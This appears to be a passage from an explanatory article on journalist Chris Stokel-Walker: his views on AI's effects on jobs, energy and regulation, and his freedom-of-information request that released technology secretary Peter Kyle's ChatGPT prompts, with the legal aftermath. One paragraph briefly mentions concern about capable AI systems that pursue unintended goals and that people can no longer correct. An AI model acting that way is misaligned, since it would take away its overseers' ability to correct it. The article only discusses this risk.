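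He is not against the technology. He expected real gains in productivity, citing forecasts from Goldman Sachs and others, but thought they would come too late to help Starmer at the next election. In the meantime, he expected people to lose jobs and young people to find it harder to get their first. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide, and noted that "affected" does not mean replaced. He had recently interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who advised young people to train as plumbers.

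Stokel-Walker's main complaint about energy was that AI companies know how much power and water their systems use but do not tell the public, so academics have to guess. Luccioni had repeatedly asked them for the numbers without success. He reported the companies' reply that AI will eventually help run energy systems more efficiently, and left listeners to decide how far to trust it. Soon afterwards he told them that asking ChatGPT 20 questions was like pouring a bottle of water down the drain, without saying that this was also a guess.

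He spoke only briefly about the extreme risks, saying that the idea of the Terminator becoming reality was "very much science fiction" and that the government ought to be talking about jobs, copyright and the environment. The book covers these risks at greater length. According to its blurb, he talks to futurologists who fear a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and asks whether the threat is realistic or a "smokescreen" for the growing power of men such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

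Researchers who worry about extinction are mostly concerned with very capable systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct. Stokel-Walker did not discuss that possibility on the podcast, and it is harder to dismiss than the Terminator. Hinton, whom he quoted on plumbing, is one of the best-known scientists to take it seriously. Stokel-Walker writes in his introduction that we are "on the cusp" of a world where machines think and make decisions as humans do. If he means that, the question of who controls them is more difficult to set aside. He may be right that the more immediate harms deserve most of a government's attention, but he would need another argument to show that the distant ones are fiction.

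### Regulation

His position on regulation draws heavily on his years of covering platforms. According to Tech Observer, he ends the book by warning against repeating the mistake made with social media, when governments let companies grow for two decades before asking questions. He argues that governments need to act sooner with AI because it will reach further, into hospitals, schools, policing and immigration.

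Regulating AI early is difficult because nobody yet knows which harms will matter, and a badly aimed law may do little good. Stokel-Walker said on Pod Save the UK that a country that is strict about the environment may also lose investment to one with laxer rules. He thought Starmer's talk of a "race" was addressed to investors more than to the public. Government is also slow, and the tools are already available. When one of the presenters complained about AI-written cookbooks on Amazon with disgusting recipes, he replied that other people would keep buying them even if she refused to.

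He offered no remedy in that conversation, but his complaint about energy suggests a modest one. A law that made companies publish their energy and water use would give governments some of the evidence they lacked with social media, and it would not require anyone to predict the future of AI.

### From chatbots to agents

Stokel-Walker has since turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. BBC Science Focus lists two of his articles on the subject, probably from around the start of 2026. In one he asked whether generative AI was "hitting a ceiling already" and looked ahead to systems that would think and act for people. Generative AI had not hit a ceiling, as the abilities of models released during 2026 have kept growing quickly. In the other article he asks how far agents that make phone calls, deal with bills and take over other household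 chores will go, and what the risks are.

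## How he obtained a minister's ChatGPT records

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the political news site PoliticsHome that he often used ChatGPT to learn where an innovation had come from and who had developed it. He called it "fantastically good" and recommended it as a tutor for difficult subjects, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. Stokel-Walker, who writes for New Scientist among other magazines, read the interview and wondered whether he could obtain the conversations. Journalists often obtain officials' emails under freedom of information (FOI) law, but public bodies had treated search-engine queries as off limits. Stokel-Walker (2025) explained in *New Scientist changed the UK's freedom of information laws in 2025* that he wanted to see whether a chatbot conversation would be more like an email or a search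 query.

### Two requests to DSIT

On 14 January he asked DSIT, the department Kyle led, for the full history of Kyle's ChatGPT account, in the form OpenAI supplies when users export their data. DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) contains the text of the request. He argued that the chats were government data, even if the account was Kyle's own, because Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT as technology secretary. The page doesn't name the requester, but when someone later asked for a copy of Stokel-Walker's request, DSIT directed them to this one.

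DSIT refused the request on 11 February on grounds of cost (DSIT, *Response*, 2025). Section 12 of the Act lets a public body refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost too much. The limit for a central government department is £600, or 24 hours of work at £25 an hour.

OpenAI's export puts the conversations in an HTML file, which opens in a web browser. A separate JSON file, formatted for computers to process, contains what DSIT called metadata about the user's interactions. Attachments also come separately. Kyle had used the account for both personal and official purposes, and DSIT calculated that making the JSON file readable and then extracting the official material would take more than 24 hours.

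In the same letter, DSIT told him he could ask for "a plain text copy of prompts and responses" that Kyle had made as secretary of state, which officials could take from the HTML file without exceeding the limit. His second request, dated the same day, used exactly this wording. DSIT released the records on 11 March. Both of its replies came on the twentieth working day, normally the last day the Act allows.

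Stokel-Walker (2025), in *The UK Government Embracing AI?*, a comment piece for The Guardian, wrote that DSIT had rejected the first request because it risked exposing Kyle's personal conversations. He left out the more important difference between the two requests, which is that the second didn't require officials to work through the JSON file. They had to separate personal material from official material under either wording. DSIT's estimate looks high, since a short program can turn JSON into readable text, though someone would still have had to decide which entries were official. Accepting the narrower wording was still sensible, because a challenge could have taken months and he gave up only the metadata, which would probably have shown when Kyle asked each question.

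### How the Act reaches a personal account

Stokel-Walker's argument about who owned the account was right. Under section 3(2)(b) of the Act, a public authority also holds information that another person holds on its behalf. So a minister's chats can fall under the Act wherever he keeps them, if they concern the department's work. DSIT relied on a tribunal decision that there must be "an appropriate connection" between the information and the authority. That case happened to involve Newcastle University, where Stokel-Walker teaches.

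The same principle already applied to private email and WhatsApp. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* gives several examples, including WhatsApp messages that the Irish prime minister's office released to the broadcaster RTÉ in 2017. The article is less reliable on Kyle. It attributes the release to his use of a government device and reports that he asked ChatGPT to draft a speech, but the published records include no speech and do not identify a device.

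Kyle probably did not use a government email address for the account. Another requester asked for ministers' ChatGPT conversations from 1 December 2024 to 17 March 2025 on accounts that used government email addresses, and DSIT replied that it held none. This isn't conclusive, because the conversations DSIT had released are undated and could be older.

### Seven questions

The release, DSIT's *Response* (2025), consists of seven questions with ChatGPT's answers in full. In one, Kyle introduced himself as the secretary of state and asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience. ChatGPT suggested four, including The Infinite Monkey Cage, which the physicist Brian Cox and the comedian Robin Ince then presented. When he asked which of the four had the most listeners, ChatGPT named both that programme and The Naked Scientists.

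ChatGPT's longest answer was to "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" It listed ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills and uncertainty about whether the investment would pay off. The ninth was a lack of government support, with a note that many small businesses did not know about government schemes or found them hard to navigate. (Stokel-Walker's Guardian piece puts this in "point seven".) The answer then listed possible solutions, including grants, subsidies and training.

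The other questions were about definitions. Kyle asked twice about digital inclusion, which means making sure everyone can get online and has the skills to use digital services. He also asked for an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background and a succinct way to explain "quantum". Peter Knight, a physicist at Imperial College London, told New Scientist that the quantum answer was "surprisingly good". But it would have been less useful to Kyle in front of an audience, because it ends by mentioning superposition, entanglement and quantization without explaining them.

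The records don't show what Kyle did with the answers. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, Simon Willison (2025) described two possibilities. Kyle might have typed in some questions out of curiosity, ignored the results and consulted his policy team and outside experts, or he could have taken the answers "as gospel" and based policy on them. Outsiders also cannot check which conversations DSIT treated as official, because the rest of the account remains private.

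Willison, who writes a blog about using LLMs, contacted Stokel-Walker to confirm the wording of a question and would have liked to see the raw data alongside the story. But DSIT's page with all seven questions is dated 11 March, two days before New Scientist published. Readers could check the story against the original documents, which is unusual for reporting about what ministers do in private.

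### Embarrassment and its limits

The story came out on 13 March, the day Keir Starmer gave a speech in Hull about using AI to make government more efficient. A government spokesperson said that Kyle did use the technology, as the cabinet minister responsible for it, but that this did not replace the "comprehensive advice he routinely receives from officials".

Stokel-Walker was scathing about the records in The Guardian the next day, and his overall response was "is this it?" He wrote that a quick Google search could have answered the question about podcast audiences and that the ten points about small businesses contained little the civil service should not already know. He was more generous about the scientific explanations but found it worrying that the minister responsible for digital inclusion had needed a definition of it.

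Some of this is fair, particularly about the small-business question. But he was also surprised at how little Kyle had used ChatGPT, and the release is poor evidence for that. It covers only official use, and Stokel-Walker himself wrote in December that DSIT had considered many of the conversations private. Seven questions from one minister also can't support his conclusion that the government's AI revolution was "all hooey". Thousands of civil servants were using other tools, which the release didn't cover.

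The trade unionists of the London Freelance Branch had a different complaint. Their *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?* asked whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest before consulting ChatGPT on how to expand the use of products like ChatGPT. There is no sign that Kyle stood to gain personally, so "conflict of interest" is probably the wrong term. But the underlying concern is reasonable, because a minister who asks a company's product how to increase demand for such products ought to get a second opinion.

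Willison supported Kyle's use of these tools, writing that a technology secretary who was not exploring them would be guilty of "a dereliction of duty", but he thought the small-business question was a bad one. He assumed that Kyle had used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in September 2023, and expected it to return roughly the average of what people had published by then. He would have asked it to brainstorm possible reasons, to suggest people to interview, or to search for recent studies and identify their authors. He considered it much safer to ask for definitions of well-established terms. From the records, Kyle seems to have been right to try the software, but to have used it badly on the one question that bore directly on policy.

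### The requests that followed

Stokel-Walker told New Scientist readers that researchers in Canada and Australia had asked him how to word their own requests. In Ireland, lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran thought the country's FOI law could cover officials' use of AI tools, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). On 10 April 2025, DSIT published at least seven replies to requests about chatbot records or the New Scientist story, none of which contained a new conversation.

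Several of the requests were very broad. One person wanted the chatbot records of all UK ministers, along with internal policies and email discussions about them. DSIT refused on cost and advised the requester to name a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates. It also refused a similar request about its own staff (*FOI2025-00257*, 2025). In response to a simpler question about its ministers, DSIT said that none except Kyle had used ChatGPT in an official capacity. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, had not done so, though she had praised the technology.

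Another reply from the same day is harder to reconcile with this. Someone had asked for the official prompts of Clark and three other DSIT ministers, and DSIT said it held relevant information but producing it would be too burdensome. Both replies could be true, because this request also covered other generative AI systems. But DSIT added that its searches had found a great deal of material unrelated to "Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history", and the requester had not asked for that history. Officials seem to have copied the explanation from a different refusal, so the reply is weak evidence that the four ministers' prompts exist.

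The original is probably DSIT's refusal of a request from Stokel-Walker. He had asked for emails between officials about his request for comment, any email sent on 13 March with a link to the story, and any Microsoft Teams message sent that day with the link, including replies and emoji. He also asked for everything posted in the same Teams chats over the next six hours. DSIT rejected the whole request under section 14 of the Act, which covers "vexatious" requests.

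A single request can be vexatious in law purely because of the work involved, whatever the requester's motives, if the burden is "grossly oppressive" and outweighs the value of the request. DSIT did not accuse Stokel-Walker of making a nuisance of himself, which is what the word suggests in ordinary English. It said that its searches had returned a large volume of material, with information it would want to withhold scattered throughout. Section 12 would not have helped it much, because the cost limit covers time spent finding and extracting information but not time spent deciding what to withhold.

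The six hours of Teams messages must have made the request much larger, since a busy chat would have moved on to other subjects. DSIT suggested narrowing it, for example to the emails about his request for comment. Stokel-Walker does not say in his December article whether he tried. He does say that he was tempted to suggest officials use ChatGPT to summarise the material, and that the government has become "much cagier" about FOI since his story, especially about AI. The refusals are consistent with that, but most followed much wider requests than the one that succeeded.

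Narrowly worded requests did not always produce records either. Someone adapted the successful request almost word for word to ask for the chatbot prompts of Sir Ian Diamond, then head of the UK Statistics Authority. The ONS replied, in *FOI reference*, that he did not use the services. The Scottish Government said that its ministers did not use LLMs for government business. Its later review, *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT*, found no attempts by ministers to reach ChatGPT from government-managed devices, though such a check would miss use on a private phone.

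New Scientist reported in April 2025 that thousands of civil servants were using Redbox, the government's own chatbot, but that departments did not keep their prompts. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at a law firm, called this surprising in Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). He accepted that the courts had not required public bodies to keep such records, but thought keeping them was good practice where officials might have used them to develop policy. The lack of records may matter more than any of the refusals, because an FOI request cannot recover conversations that departments did not keep.

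### Whether the law changed

New Scientist ran Stokel-Walker's account of this on 22 December 2025 under a headline crediting the magazine with changing the UK's FOI laws. He may not have written the headline, but he wrote in his opening sentence that he had set "a legal precedent". Taken literally, both claims are wrong. Only Parliament can change the Act, and it had not done so. A binding precedent comes from a ruling that later tribunals must follow, and no tribunal considered Kyle's chats because DSIT handed them over. DSIT's decision does not bind other departments, and DSIT itself could argue differently next time.

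DSIT cited a legal precedent when it refused his request for internal messages. In that 2018 decision, the Upper Tribunal, whose rulings bind the tribunal below it, agreed that burden alone can make a request vexatious, even if there is a clear public interest in the information.

The closest ruling on AI came from the lower First-tier Tribunal in 2025. Thomas Elsbury, who runs a tax-claims business, had asked HMRC, the UK tax authority, how the team that checks research tax relief used LLMs. HMRC first said it held the information but would not release it. After he complained to the Information Commissioner, it refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The tribunal compared this reversal to forcing a genie back into its bottle, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It gave HMRC 35 working days to say whether it had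 the information, and then to release it or give proper grounds for refusing.

The tribunal also thought HMRC's silence was strengthening suspicions that its officers were using AI, "perhaps in an unauthorised manner". Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC* quotes the passage. The ruling should help people who want to know how public bodies use AI, but it was not about chat logs, and First-tier rulings do not bind later tribunals. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), published on the same day as Stokel-Walker's article, dealt with a request about ChatGPT use but settled even less. The Information Commissioner found that the Home Office probably held no relevant information, so he did not need to decide whether he would have ordered its release.

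In May 2026, he gained better support when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of this guidance is about members of the public who write their requests with AI, but a short passage covers officials' own use. If staff use AI for work, both the prompts and the output are subject to the Act. Any past conversations the software keeps are recorded information, and the authority must search them when a request covers them. DSIT had accepted much the same thing in March 2025, and the ICO was now advising every authority under the Act to do so.

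The ICO's announcement, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), quotes one of its managers as saying that the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements". On that view, the Act already covered Kyle's official chats, and Stokel-Walker was apparently the first person to get a government to act on it. That is less than the headline claims, but still a considerable achievement. Tim Turner, a data protection expert, told him at the time, "I'm surprised that you got them."

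It is still unclear whether search histories can be obtained in the same way. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* says earlier requests for them failed on the grounds that a search produces no new information. The article calls this distinction confusing, because Google also builds a results page for each query. It also says the prospect of publication might put officials off using AI at all. The Commissioner's guidance on chatbots depends on whether a record exists and concerns official work, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a stored search history.

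Any change to the law may go against requesters. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that ministers were considering a lower cost limit, which mySociety's *The growing case to protect FOI* (2026) opposes. The limit is set in secondary legislation, and a minister said in April that any change would face parliamentary scrutiny, according to Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information* (2026). The Commissioner's office has separately floated ideas such as restricting requests to UK residents and making requesters prove their identity, which would need an Act of Parliament, as Mishcon de Reya's *Is the ICO exploring ways to gut the FOI Act?* (2026) points out. A lower cost limit is the more direct threat to requests like Stokel-Walker's, because the current limit stopped his first one and DSIT never said how far below £600 his second one came.
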